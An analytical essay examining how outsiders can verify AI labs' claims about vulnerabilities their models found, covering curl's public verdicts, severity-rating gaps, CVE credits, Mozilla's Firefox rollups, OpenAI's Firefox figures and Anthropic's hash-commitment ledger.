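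Curl's count is useful because outsiders can contest it. Since 26 October the project has asked for reports of low and medium severity as public issues on GitHub, and only high and critical ones stay private. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Scrutinize our assessments* that an issue starts as "ASSESS" and then moves to a severity level or to "NONE", and that the maintainers will reconsider if someone makes a convincing objection. Anyone who doubts the figure of five can read the 45 issues and dispute it. Outside the project, the CVE system has an appeals process, and another body can issue a record that curl has refused. A lab could not copy this arrangement for serious flaws without helping attackers, but over 90% of the reports curl has received in recent years were below high severity.

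Garrity recounts that Anthropic's Mythos had earlier reported five findings in curl, of which the maintainers judged one a vulnerability, one an ordinary bug and three false positives. The maintainers are not simply hostile to AI. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) credits the security company Aisle, whose engineers use AI tools, with 35 published vulnerabilities over about a year, more than any other group or person has found in curl, and praises the skilled people behind those reports. The 35 counts only successes, so it can't be compared with an 11% success rate without knowing how many reports Aisle sent.

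### Who decides what is serious

Most of the attention Glasswing received in the spring was for high- and critical-severity flaws. Garrity looked at the findings that both Claude and the maintainer had rated as of early September. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers had given those ratings to 51.3%.

Garrity doesn't give the number of findings behind these percentages. It is probably small, since a maintainer's rating typically exists only where the project has published an advisory. Anthropic also reports the findings it considers serious first, so the 91.5% doesn't show that Claude rates almost everything as serious. But the gap is wide on the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, and Help Net Security found a similar pattern in an earlier, smaller comparison of 27 flaws with CVE records. Claude had rated eight of them critical, and the maintainers'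 and independent scores supported only one of those ratings. Of the 14 ratings that differed, 13 were too high.

In two of these cases, the model overrated a flaw's severity, which depends partly on how people deploy the software and is therefore hard to judge from source code. In Temporal Server, which runs automated workflows, Claude rated as critical a flaw that let an attacker control other users' workflows. The maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. Claude also rated a flaw in the storage software MinIO as critical. An outside firm rated it high, and the maintainer rated it medium because the attack required a secret key and allowed only reading.

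The outside firms agree with Claude much more than the maintainers do. On the November dashboard, Anthropic compares the firms' severity ratings with Claude's for 1,868 findings and reports exact agreement on 88.0%. Anthropic says the firms tend to rate lower because they take a project's own severity rules into account. They rated almost as many findings high or critical as Claude did (76% against 77%), but kept the critical rating for only 170 of the 302 findings that Claude had called critical.

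This agreement may partly reflect which findings were included. In May, reviewers confirmed as high or critical only 62% of the findings that Claude had rated that way. In the November table, the equivalent share is 96%. The table covers only findings on the ledger, which are those Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and Anthropic prioritizes serious ones. If a firm downgrades a finding from high to low, the finding may never reach the ledger, so the comparison would omit that disagreement. This explanation is likely but not certain. Either way, the 88.0% figure can't be taken to represent everything the firms reviewed.

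Sometimes a single count combines ratings from several judges. In May Anthropic estimated that it had disclosed 530 high- or critical-severity bugs. It used the firms' or maintainers' ratings for the reviewed reports, where it had them, and Claude's ratings for the direct reports. Claude had rated 175 of the direct reports high or critical, so up to a third of the 530 were supported only by the model's rating. Readers can work this out because Anthropic explained the method next to the number.

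### The estimate of nearly 3,900 serious flaws

In its May update, Anthropic also said Mythos Preview was on track to have found nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities in open-source code, even if it found nothing more. Claude had rated 6,202 candidates high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from the outside firms, had assessed 1,752 of these, found 1,587 valid and confirmed 1,094, or 62.4% of those assessed, as high or critical. Anthropic applied that percentage to all 6,202 candidates to get its estimate.

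The multiplication is right, and gives 3,873. It assumes that the 4,450 findings still waiting would do as well as those already assessed. The 1,752 were clearly not typical of all candidates, but the forecast doesn't need them to be, because it covers only findings that Claude rated high or critical. Echo's caveat therefore weakens the forecast less than it weakens the overall true positive rate. The forecast does depend on how Anthropic picked the 1,752 from that group, which the update does not explain. If the firms started with the critical ratings, or with the bugs that were easiest to reproduce, the remaining findings would probably do worse.

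If the remaining findings held up only half as often as those already reviewed, the total would be about 2,500. To bring it below 2,000, they would have to hold up about a fifth of the time. Between May and November the firms reviewed 4,476 more findings and judged 95.7% of them valid, a higher share than before. This is weak evidence against such a drop, because it concerns validity, not severity, and the later batch includes findings from other models.

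The forecast also depends on who judges severity. Of the valid findings that Claude had rated high or critical, the reviewers in May agreed with the rating on 69%. Going by Garrity's percentages, maintainers agreed on at most 56%. By the maintainers' standard, the forecast would fall to roughly 3,100, if the flaws they have rated so far are typical. "Thousands" remains accurate after any of these adjustments, but "nearly 3,900" is more precise than the evidence allows. Anthropic could have given a range, or settled most of the doubt by having the firms assess a random sample of a few hundred waiting findings.

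### 629 patched, 217 fixed

Anthropic counts 629 findings as patched on its November dashboard. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed in Anthropic's own ledger on the same date, and the press reported the lower number.

Poireault gives VulnCheck's breakdown of the ledger's 7,349 entries: 4,866 reported to maintainers, 217 fixed, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn. The reported and fixed entries add up to 5,083, four short of the dashboard's total of 5,087, so the ledger and the dashboard cover practically the same reports. The 412 patches missing from the ledger are therefore almost certainly for vulnerabilities among the 4,866 entries it lists only as reported.

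Anthropic's rules may explain this. The company reveals a finding's project and identifier only when the disclosure window closes, which can be about 45 days after a patch under the convention it follows. Until then, the dashboard could count a flaw as patched while its ledger entry still reads "disclosed". This is an inference from the definitions, which Anthropic does not state explicitly.

The disclosure window also can't explain the whole gap. By early September, the dashboard already counted 421 vulnerabilities as patched, while the ledger listed 202 as fixed. Most of the 219 patches missing from the ledger were due to be revealed by November if Anthropic kept to about 45 days. Yet the ledger gained only 15 fixed entries in that time, and the gap nearly doubled. Anthropic may be slow to publish details after the window closes. Garrity found that it updated the ledger rarely and in bulk.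 VulnCheck also suspects a bug that inflates the number of entries marked "disclosed". Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, so they can't confirm about two thirds of the patches Anthropic counts.

VulnCheck wrote that 15 more findings were fixed in two months, but Anthropic's count of patches rose by 208 over the same period. The 15 reflects how quickly Anthropic publishes fixes and may be a poor measure of how quickly maintainers make them, so the ledger does not show that fixes have stalled.

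The patch rate also depends on the total used. The 629 patches are 12% of the findings Anthropic has reported and under 2% of all candidates. The 12% is the fairer measure of how maintainers are coping, because they can't fix a flaw nobody has told them about. The lower figure measures how much of Claude's output has led to a repair so far, although nobody knows how many of the candidates need one.

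### What bug bounties count

In a bug-bounty program, the owner of some software pays outsiders who report flaws in it. Owners have published statistics on these programs for years, and they usually accept only a small share of submissions. Facebook said that it received 14,763 submissions in 2013 and judged 687 of them, under 5%, valid and eligible for a reward. By comparison, curl's 11% for an unreviewed batch looks ordinary. Anthropic's 94.2% isn't directly comparable with these rates because it excludes unreviewed candidates and includes duplicates, which a bounty program normally wouldn't pay for a second time.

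A bounty payment is stronger evidence than the finder's own tally because the owner spends its own money to admit a flaw in its own product, and would save money by refusing. The owner will therefore probably err towards paying for too few flaws. A finder doesn't have to pay for the flaws it reports, and a lab that sells the model has a reason to count generously. In Anthropic's program, the finder also pays the firms that judge its findings. The closest equivalent to a bounty payment there is a maintainer's patch, which takes the maintainer time. Bounties are still imperfect evidence, because an owner can call a real flaw ineligible and the amounts depend on its budget as well as on the severity of the flaw.

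Bounty data can also show how much a program contributes. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of the Chrome and Firefox programs. Google had paid about $580,000 for 501 reports, and Mozilla about $570,000 for 190. Both programs compared well with the cost of hiring full-time researchers. The reports accounted for 28% of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's. The denominator is every flaw the browser makers patched and announced, whoever found it. Anthropic's dashboard has no equivalent, so a reader can't tell whether its 629 patches are a large or small share of the repairs the affected projects made.

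Curl also ran a bug bounty, which received almost 600 reports in a little over six years, a small fraction of them valid (Stenberg, 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*). By then curl had paid for about 80 vulnerabilities, or one for every seven or eight reports. Seven experienced maintainers assessed the reports, usually answering within an hour. The bounty also attracted people who sent in whatever an AI model had produced, so curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026 to remove that incentive.

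According to Stenberg, the invented reports had almost disappeared by spring, though improvements in the models over the same months may be part of the reason. The total number of reports did not fall. Curl received hundreds in the months before October, all written with some help from AI, and most of the people who sent them could no longer have been hoping for money from curl.

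## Linking findings to public vulnerability records

Unlike curl, most projects don't publish their verdicts, so the closest public substitute is usually a CVE record. A lab can cite the record's number beside a claim, as OpenAI did with the Chrome flaw, and anyone can look it up. The record's strength as evidence depends on who issued it and what they wrote in it.

### How a flaw gets a CVE number

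Organizations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) issue the numbers. Most are software makers that number the flaws in their own products, as wolfSSL did with the certificate flaw and as Mozilla does for Firefox. Others, such as VulnCheck, issue numbers for software they didn't write. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) mentions VulnCheck's free service for people who want to report a vulnerability. Typically, a finder reports a flaw, and the CNA reserves a number while the maintainer works on a fix, then publishes the record once the fix is out. The record identifies the product and the affected versions and describes the flaw, often in one sentence.

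Users need those details to decide whether to update. The credit field is optional because users don't need the finder's name and some finders would rather stay anonymous. A CNA can use the field to credit people, organizations or tools, but the wording isn't standardized. As VulnCheck pointed out in April 2026, the credits are incomplete and sometimes inconsistent because each CNA fills in the field its own way.

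A CVE record is useful evidence about a lab because somebody else publishes it. Mozilla has nothing to gain by inventing a flaw in Firefox, so when it issues a record for one, a reader can be fairly sure that the flaw existed and that Mozilla accepted the report. A lab that lists a CVE number beside each finding, instead of giving only a total, also lets a skeptic pick ten at random and look them up. The evidence is weaker when the organization issuing the record doesn't maintain the software, since the maintainer may not agree that there is a vulnerability. It would be weaker still if a lab issued the records for its own findings.

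### Garrity's search for Anthropic's CVEs

When Glasswing launched, Anthropic had not published a complete list of the CVEs its researchers had found. In mid-April, Garrity searched the CVE database for the word "Anthropic" and read all 75 records it returned. Thirty-five concerned flaws in Anthropic's own tools, such as Claude Code, or in other companies' software that connects to them. The other 40 credited Anthropic or researchers working with it, so counting all 75 as Anthropic's findings would have nearly doubled the total.

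The 40 records, as VulnCheck lists them, use five forms of credit:

| Credit | Records | Model mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Seven named researchers "using Claude from Anthropic" | 28 (Firefox) | Claude, no version |
| "Calif.io in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research" | 9 (8 wolfSSL, 1 NGINX Plus) | Claude, no version |
| "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic" | 1 (FreeBSD) | Claude, no version |
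| "Nicholas Carlini from Anthropic" | 1 (wolfSSL) | None |
| Two researchers at Aisle and "Alex Gaynor (Anthropic)" | 1 (OpenSSL) | None |

All 40 records in Garrity's April tally mention Anthropic, but none mentions Glasswing. A credit to Anthropic is weak evidence that a flaw was found through its restricted-access program, because its staff also find flaws with publicly available models. CNAs had published 30 of the 40 records before Glasswing launched on 7 April. Mozilla published 22 of those on 24 February, and the number matches an earlier claim by Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6, a publicly available model, had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. If these are the same flaws, more than half of the flaws in the tally were found without restricted access.

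Those 22 flaws also show how outsiders can check a claim against public records. They can count the records, see that Mozilla credited researchers using Claude, and compare the severities. Anthropic said that Mozilla had rated 14 of the flaws high, which is fewer than in Garrity's table, where 21 of the 22 score 8.8 or above on a ten-point scale and "high" starts at 7.

Garrity tied only one CVE directly to Glasswing: CVE-2026-4747, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Mythos Preview reportedly found and exploited without human help. But FreeBSD credits the discovery to "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic", and the record came out twelve days before Glasswing launched. The link to Glasswing and Mythos Preview probably comes from Anthropic's own publications. If so, the CVE record confirms the flaw, but readers have only Anthropic's word for which model found it and under which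 program.

Even Anthropic's role is unclear in some of the other credits. Anthropic uses Calif, among other firms, for triage, so Calif's name in a record might mean that it found the flaw or that it checked and reported one of Claude's candidates. In the OpenSSL record, a reader can't tell whether the researchers from Aisle and Anthropic worked together or found the flaw separately. Garrity's summary mistakenly puts all nine wolfSSL records in the Calif group, although his own table credits one of them, the certificate flaw, to Carlini alone.

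### From 40 to 442

Garrity continued his count and widened the search to GitHub advisories, changes to the Linux kernel's code and Anthropic's ledger. He also reads advisories by hand to catch flaws that a word search would miss. In July he reported that 126 of Anthropic's findings had led to published CVEs. By 9 November, VulnCheck had tracked 442 CVEs attributable to Anthropic, more than twice the 217 fixed vulnerabilities on the ledger. The list is public, so anyone can check its entries.

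An outsider therefore found more of Anthropic's results than Anthropic had listed, even though critics accuse the company of exaggerating. But Garrity counts every CVE he can trace to Anthropic, apparently including the 30 from before the launch, while the ledger covers only findings for which Anthropic published a commitment hash. Some of the extra CVEs probably belong to findings whose identifiers Anthropic hasn't yet revealed. Those findings could explain part of the gap between the ledger and the dashboard's 629 patches.

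The method is also partly circular. When Garrity's only evidence that Anthropic was involved is the ledger, the CVE record confirms that the flaw was real, but crediting Anthropic still depends on the company's own statement.

Garrity divided the 442 by the 93,450 CVEs published in 2026 so far and got about 0.5%. The percentage is correct but hard to interpret, because a record for a cryptography library on billions of devices counts the same as one for an obscure WordPress plugin, and several companies issue CVEs for WordPress plugins in bulk. The share of serious flaws in widely used software would be more informative.

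CVE numbers also let outsiders check whether attackers have used the flaws. VulnCheck keeps its own list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, and two of the 442 were on it in November. For the July report, Garrity had combined his data with data from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative, which tracks flaws found with AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 vulnerabilities in the combined set, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all vulnerabilities in the first half of the year.

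The low number could mean that Anthropic overstated the danger, as Garrity argues, or that the program works, since defenders get early access so that they can fix flaws before attackers use them. It is also early to judge, because the median time from a CVE's publication to its appearance on VulnCheck's list was 80 days in the first half of 2026, and Garrity seems to have added most of the 442 to the tally after July.

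### Three lists that disagree

Anthropic publishes vulnerability identifiers in its ledger and in separate lists of CVEs and GHSAs. When Garrity compared them in early September, the ledger had 82 CVEs and 77 GHSAs, while the separate lists had 70 CVEs and 49 GHSAs.

None of these numbers matches the dashboard, which at the time counted 462 advisories for 421 patched findings. The ledger lists 159 CVEs and GHSAs in total, about a third of the dashboard's advisory count. Anthropic lists identifiers only after a delay, so some shortfall is normal, but the delay doesn't explain why its own lists disagree with each other. Garrity suspects that AI helped compile the ledger and that people didn't review it enough. Anthropic may also have updated the lists at different times.

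Anyone can still read the record for each identifier, so the differences between the lists don't make the flaws less real. But a researcher who starts from the CVE list will miss at least a dozen CVEs that are on the ledger, and researchers using either list can't tell which one is complete. Anthropic could easily fix this by generating all three lists from the same data.

The ledger also listed fewer identifiers (159) than findings it then marked as fixed (202), so at least 43 of those findings had no identifier listed, unless several shared one. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports another mismatch, in which OpenAI described two Chrome flaws that an attacker could chain together, but Google assigned a single CVE.

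### Firefox 150: 271 bugs and three credits

In April, Mozilla announced that Firefox 150 fixed the 271 vulnerabilities Mythos Preview had found. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* noted that the official advisory listed more than 40 CVEs, only three of which credited Claude. SecurityWeek inferred that many of the 271 were probably minor, or not serious enough for a public CVE. This was a reasonable guess from the advisory alone, since Mozilla had not said what types of flaws they were.

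It was mostly wrong. Two weeks after the announcement, Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explained how the advisory worked. Mozilla normally gives a flaw reported by outsiders its own CVE and credits them, but it groups flaws found by its staff into "rollups", single CVE records that each cover many bugs. Firefox 150 had three rollups, which covered 154, 55 and 107 bugs. Mozilla's engineers had run Mythos Preview themselves, so the 271 bugs it found counted as internal.

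The three CVEs credited to Claude came from a separate effort by Anthropic's own security researchers, who had sent those reports to Mozilla a couple of months earlier. None of the three were among the 271 bugs that Mozilla announced, so an outsider who searched the advisory for credits to Claude would have missed all 271.

Mozilla also published its severity ratings for the 271, which were 180 high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A third were moderate or low, so SecurityWeek was right that many were less serious, though most were rated high. Mozilla gives that rating to flaws that an attacker could trigger through normal use, such as a visit to a web page. It generally judges by the kind of crash, without building an attack to see whether one would work. The 180 were serious bugs by a browser maker's usual standard, but Firefox has several layers of defense, and a single high-severity bug is usually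 not enough to get through them and take over a computer.

The three rollups add up to 316 bugs, 45 more than the 271 credited to Mythos. Mozilla attributed the difference to its other methods, including other models, manual inspection and fuzzing (feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it crash). Readers can confirm that 271 fits within the total but have to trust Mozilla on how many of the bugs Mythos found. Mozilla is more credible than Anthropic on this point because each bug it counts is a defect in its own browser. It also published 12 of the bug reports months earlier than usual, including one on a 20-year-old flaw, and admitted that its choice of reports was "somewhat arbitrary".

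Mozilla then took one paragraph to compare the 271 with all the security bugs it fixed in April, a comparison that Anthropic's dashboard lacks. Of the 423 bugs fixed that month, outsiders had reported 41, and Mozilla had found another 111 besides the 271. Mythos also accounted for about a third of those 111, which were fixed in other releases. In total, Mythos found roughly 308 of the 423 bugs, or 73%.

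Rollups continued for at least two more months. On 30 June, Mozilla (2026) published one for Firefox 152.0.4 that credits three people and the Mozilla Fuzzing Team for "memory safety bugs" and does not mention a model. One of the three, Christian Holler, also co-wrote Mozilla's post on its work with Mythos, but the credit doesn't show whether AI helped find these bugs.

Mozilla has since started publishing a separate advisory for each memory safety bug its staff find, in anticipation of a possible change to the CVE rules, according to Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*. This makes individual bugs easier to trace, but vulnerability counts from before and after the change are not comparable. stack.watch's *Mozilla Firefox Open source web browser* lists 929 Firefox vulnerabilities for 2026 up to 10 November, against 189 for all of 2025. The 316 bugs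 in April's rollups needed only three CVEs, but could need 316 under the new practice. Some of the increase must come from this change, though the yearly totals don't show how much.

### OpenAI's 81 flaws and Firefox 159

OpenAI made a similar claim in November. On the 5th, it announced a new model for approved Daybreak Red customers in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), OpenAI said the model had found 81 new flaws in Firefox, all of which Mozilla rated high, and had supplied evidence and repeatable tests for them. OpenAI also said the model had shown that 30 known issues were worse than people had thought. InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) adds that OpenAI's team sent Mozilla the evidence and suggested fixes.

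Mozilla released Firefox 159 on 27 October. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) lists 167 CVEs, of which 108 were high severity, 52 moderate and 7 low. If all 81 of OpenAI's flaws are in that release, they make up three quarters of its high-severity CVEs. That is possible, but the total is weak confirmation, since any claim of up to 108 high-severity flaws would also have fitted. The fixes may also be spread over several releases. OpenAI said that Mozilla "began" to include them soon after it received the reports, and Mozilla published further advisories for Firefox 159.0.1 on 3 November and Firefox 160 a week later.

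The credits in Mozilla's advisories are a better test than the totals. OpenAI's staff reported these flaws from outside, so under Mozilla's normal process each should have its own CVE and a credit. Mozilla had already done this in the summer for two high-severity flaws in Firefox 153, which it credited to "Amy Burnett of OpenAI" (Mozilla, 2026). Readers can check the 81 by counting the high-severity entries that credit OpenAI in the advisory for Firefox 159 (2026-118) and those for the releases around it. The same search would not have worked for the 271, because Mozilla's own staff had run the model.

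Such a count would still not show which model found the flaws. Burnett's credit names a person and a company, and would look the same if she had found both flaws by hand. The 30 re-rated issues are harder to trace because they had reports before OpenAI looked at them and may not lead to new CVEs. An outsider would need to see Mozilla's ratings before and after the change.

Press coverage has not settled the matter. Bot Mutiny repeats another outlet's report that Mozilla credited OpenAI in the Firefox 159 advisory, but says it did not check. One credit would show that OpenAI contributed, but it wouldn't support OpenAI's figure of 81. The headline of TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) describes all 167 fixed flaws as discovered with OpenAI's AI, which is more than twice the number OpenAI claimed a week later.

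### The jump in serious CVEs in June

Credits miss most of the flaws Glasswing partners find in their own products, because these companies have no need to credit the lab whose model they used. Industry-wide CVE totals include such a flaw if the company publishes a CVE for it. Epoch AI, a research group, counted high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 well-known organizations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Linux and Mozilla, and left out other sources to avoid noisy reports. The June 2026 count was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly count before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

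This is good evidence that something changed in the months after the announcement. It doesn't depend on any lab's own numbers, and a jump of that size above the previous record is unlikely to be ordinary variation. Mozilla's security fixes also rose, from 20 or 30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April.

Epoch AI says that some of the increase is almost certainly due to AI making flaws easier to find, but that greater interest in looking for them may also have contributed. The totals don't separate flaws found through Glasswing from those found through Daybreak or by companies that used publicly available models. Nobody knows how many of these flaws the same companies would have found without AI if they had put as many people on the search. Anthropic could cite the increase as a sign that AI is changing security work, but not as a measure of what Glasswing achieved.

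Changes in numbering practice can also distort such totals. Mozilla, one of the 21 organizations, will have inflated figures later because of its switch from rollups to separate CVEs. The switch probably didn't inflate June's figures, since Mozilla was still using a rollup on the last day of that month. If anything, rollups kept the earlier figures down, since Mozilla published 180 high-severity bugs in April under no more than three records.

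### Flaws and reports that leave no record

When a maintainer fixes an open-source flaw without announcing it, the code change is still public, but an outsider has to know where to look. A lab can help by linking to the change, and Garrity already uses Linux kernel changes this way. Such a link is weaker evidence than a CVE record, because a maintainer may accept a harmless improvement without agreeing that it fixes a vulnerability.

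A bank that repairs a flaw in its own payment system has no outside users to warn, so it has no reason to request a CVE. Many of the flaws that Glasswing partners found may be of this kind, so the 129,000 vulnerabilities they reported could all be real and still leave few public records. Companies that sell their software also aren't required to assign CVEs to flaws they find themselves, and Mozilla notes that some browser makers don't. A missing record is therefore poor evidence that a lab or its partners invented a finding.

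Rejected reports usually leave no CVE record, so CVE records can give a minimum for the number of real flaws but not a true positive rate. If one lab sends maintainers 100 correct reports and another sends 1,000 reports of which 900 are wrong, both could end up with 100 CVEs, even though the second lab wasted a great deal of the maintainers' time. To calculate a true positive rate, readers need someone to publish the failures as well, as curl did with the 40 reports it decided were not vulnerabilities.

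Flaws that still have no patch normally have no published record yet, so a lab has nothing to link to, even if it found the flaw months ago and can describe it exactly. According to Anthropic's November figures, most of the flaws it has reported are still unpatched.

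## Sealed commitments: proving a finding existed before showing it

A lab with no public record to link to can still publish a commitment hash, a short fingerprint of a secret document about the flaw. When the lab later releases the document, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and compare the two. A match shows that the lab had this exact document by the time it published the fingerprint.

### How a hash commitment works

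A hash function turns a text of any length into an output of fixed length, and the same text always gives the same output. A toy version numbers the letters from 1 to 26, multiplies each letter's number by its position in the word, adds the results and keeps the last two digits. The name of the compression library "zlib" gives 26 + 24 + 27 + 8 = 85. Suppose a researcher who has found a flaw in zlib publishes "85" today and plans to reveal the name once there is a patch.

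A commitment should be binding, meaning the researcher can't change the text afterwards. The toy function isn't binding, because "git" also gives 85 (7 + 18 + 60). The researcher could wait to see which of the two projects announced a serious flaw, then claim to have meant that one. A commitment should also be hiding, meaning nobody can learn the text from the hash. The toy function fails here too, because a reader could work out the number for every well-known project and end up with a short list of candidates.

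A real hash function such as SHA-3 solves the first problem. Its 512-bit version, SHA3-512, produces 128 hexadecimal digits, and changing one letter of the text gives a completely different hash. Two texts with the same hash must exist, but finding a pair by trial and error would take about 2^256 attempts, far more than any computer could make.

A hash can still give away the sealed text if the text is easy to guess. Reversing SHA-3 is infeasible, but if the sealed text is just "zlib", a reader can hash the names of a few thousand projects and find the one that matches. The researcher can prevent this by hashing the name together with a long random string, called a salt, and keeping the salt secret until it is time to reveal the name. A salt of 128 random bits has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and a machine that tested a trillion per second would need around 10^19 years to try them all.

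Anthropic first published commitments, in the form of hashes, on the day it launched Glasswing. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) acknowledged that some of their claims were hard to verify because they could not name the software, so they promised to publish the document behind each hash later. The appendix lists 15 hashes, covering items such as browser exploits and a way past a phone's lock screen.

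Carlini and colleagues conceded in a footnote that a hash proves nothing about the contents of the files, which "could be empty". Outsiders can rule out literally empty files, because the post uses the 224-bit version of SHA-3, which gives an empty file a hash beginning 6b4e0342, and none of the 15 hashes begins that way. But a file of random characters would be just as worthless, and outsiders could not rule that out until Anthropic opened the file.

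### Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic extended the idea from 15 documents to well over a thousand when it opened its ledger on 22 May. The document behind each hash is in JSON, a text format made up of named fields. Anthropic lists what it contains:

- the finding's identifier, title, project and type of bug
- the exact version of the code, and where in it the flaw is
- when Claude discovered the flaw and when the entry was created
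- the severity ratings from Claude and the outside firm
- a description, technical details and steps to reproduce the flaw
- a SHA-256 hash of the proof of concept, the file or program that triggers the flaw

The last item is itself a commitment, so Anthropic can release the report without the working attack, and readers could still check the attack if it came out later.

A single extra space would change the hash, so Anthropic uses a canonical layout with sorted fields, no spaces between them and one standard text encoding. Any field unknown or left out at the time appears as "null".

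Anthropic's list of fields doesn't include a salt. The long free-text fields probably serve the same purpose, because anyone who could guess a technical description word for word would already know the flaw. An entry with "null" in most of its fields would be much less protected. Adding a random field would remove the doubt with almost no extra work.

The public sees more of each entry as the finding moves through disclosure:

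| Stage | What the ledger shows |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic tells the maintainer | The hash and a commitment date |
| After Anthropic sends the report | Also the status, severity ratings and discovery date |
| After the disclosure window closes | Also the identifier, project and type of bug, with a link to the finding's own page |

To check a revealed finding, an outsider downloads the sealed document from the finding's page, computes its SHA-3-512 hash with a free tool and looks for the same hash in the ledger. A copy of the ledger that somebody else saved earlier is best, because Anthropic controls both the finding's page and the ledger and could in principle replace the document and the hash together. The outsider can then download the version of the code that the document names and follow the steps to reproduce the flaw. This can take an expert much longer than comparing hashes, which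 takes seconds, but it is the only part of the check that tests whether the flaw is real.

Sealing the severity ratings lets outsiders detect later changes to them. Claude has often rated flaws higher than maintainers did, and a lab in that position might be tempted to lower the model's ratings after seeing the maintainers' ratings. If an outside firm revises its own rating, Anthropic shows the new rating next to the sealed one.

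### Withdrawn, duplicate and corrected entries

A lab could seal thousands of guesses about vulnerabilities and reveal only those that maintainers later confirmed, making it look better at finding vulnerabilities than it is. Anthropic's main protection against this is its rule never to remove a hash from the ledger, which lets outsiders count the entries it has not opened.

Besides marking duplicates, Anthropic marks an entry "withdrawn" if it retracts the finding, learns that the issue was already known, or edits the details, which creates a new hash and a new entry. If it adds either mark before the reveal, the public sees only the hash, the commitment date and the mark. If it adds the mark after the reveal, the entry keeps its identifier and advisories, and Anthropic adds the date of the change and any recorded reason. In rare cases, Anthropic may undo a reveal by withholding the report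 and the sealed document while leaving the hash and identifiers in place.

Anthropic also keeps corrections visible. It strikes through an advisory number published by mistake, and it keeps a wrong patch date on the finding's timeline in an entry worded as a correction. These are good rules, stricter than those most companies follow for their own web pages.

Sealed commitments leave one large gap because Anthropic has no duty to open withdrawn or duplicate entries that it closed before a reveal. Withdrawn and duplicate entries made up more than a quarter of the ledger in November. An outsider can see that Anthropic dropped an entry but can't tell a genuine duplicate from a false alarm the company would rather not disclose.

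The ledger entry linked to a revealed flaw can change. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* matched CVE-2026-26980, a flaw in the publishing platform Ghost, to the finding ANT-2026-H5T8XKWR. Anthropic's November dashboard lists the same CVE under ANT-2026-69D8H6RP. The identifier is part of the sealed document, so the two findings must have different hashes. This is within the rules if the entry Garrity saw is still on the ledger, marked as withdrawn or duplicate. But showing what Anthropic had sealed by June requires the hash that was public then.

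### What a hash proves, and from what date

A hash on the ledger shows that an exact text existed by the time outsiders first saw the hash. It can't show that Anthropic knew of the wolfSSL certificate flaw before the public did, because wolfSSL had published its CVE record six weeks before the ledger opened. By then, anyone could have written about the flaw from public information. Anthropic's statement that it knew of the flaw on 26 March rests on its own records, which wolfSSL could confirm or deny.

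The evidence is much stronger if outsiders saw the hash before the patch. Suppose someone saved the ledger on 22 May, and a document released in August, soon after the fix, matches a hash in that copy. Anthropic must have known the details by 22 May, so it can't have copied them from the fix. For the 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, an early enough hash would show that Anthropic had found the flaw independently and reported it late.

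A hash doesn't show that the flaw is real or that a model found it. A lab can seal a false positive as easily as a critical vulnerability. Roughly 30,000 of the candidates Anthropic counted by November aren't on the ledger, and the hashes on the ledger are no evidence that those other candidates exist.

Anthropic has changed its description of what the dates prove. In May, according to a news aggregator's copy of the dashboard, Anthropic wrote that the ledger allowed a finding's existence and commitment date to "be proved without revealing its content". In November, it promised only that readers could check details released later against the hashes. It added that "Date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the date it computed or first listed the hash.

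The November wording is the accurate one. Many of the findings on the ledger in May were weeks or months old, and a hash that first appeared on 22 May can't prove any date before then. The caveat also means that an entry dated March could have a hash that Anthropic computed in October, perhaps after editing the document. Anthropic doesn't say how often the two dates differ. The company's list of changes between updates, which goes back to August, doesn't include this change in wording. Outsiders can compare the two versions only because somebody else saved the old page.

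Anthropic also promised more in an early description of the ledger than it delivered. Its *Disclosure ledger* page said that a finding's hash was "published immediately as proof of possession" once an outside firm had validated the finding. Most of the findings Anthropic had reported by May had never gone to an outside firm. The hashes also did not appear immediately, since Garrity had counted only two updates by early September.

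Bulk updates weaken the evidence because all the hashes in a batch become public on the same day. An entry with a 10 June commitment date that first appeared in the 26 August update doesn't prove that the finding existed during the 11 weeks in between. Garrity also complained about the ledger's public reveal dates. After the late-August update, the date listed for each revealed finding was not the day it had actually appeared, so a researcher who used those dates to measure how promptly Anthropic publishes would get the wrong answer.

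The ledger has since become more current. On 2 November, its newest entry had a commitment date of 1 November, so the unproven gap for that entry is about a day.

### Dates that don't depend on the lab

Anyone can give the ledger an independent date by recording it somewhere that Anthropic doesn't control. The day after Anthropic opened the ledger, Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, described it on the public oss-security mailing list and noted that it had up to 1,611 entries. His message is good evidence of the number of entries on 23 May, but it doesn't include the hashes, so nobody can use it to check whether Anthropic has since changed them.

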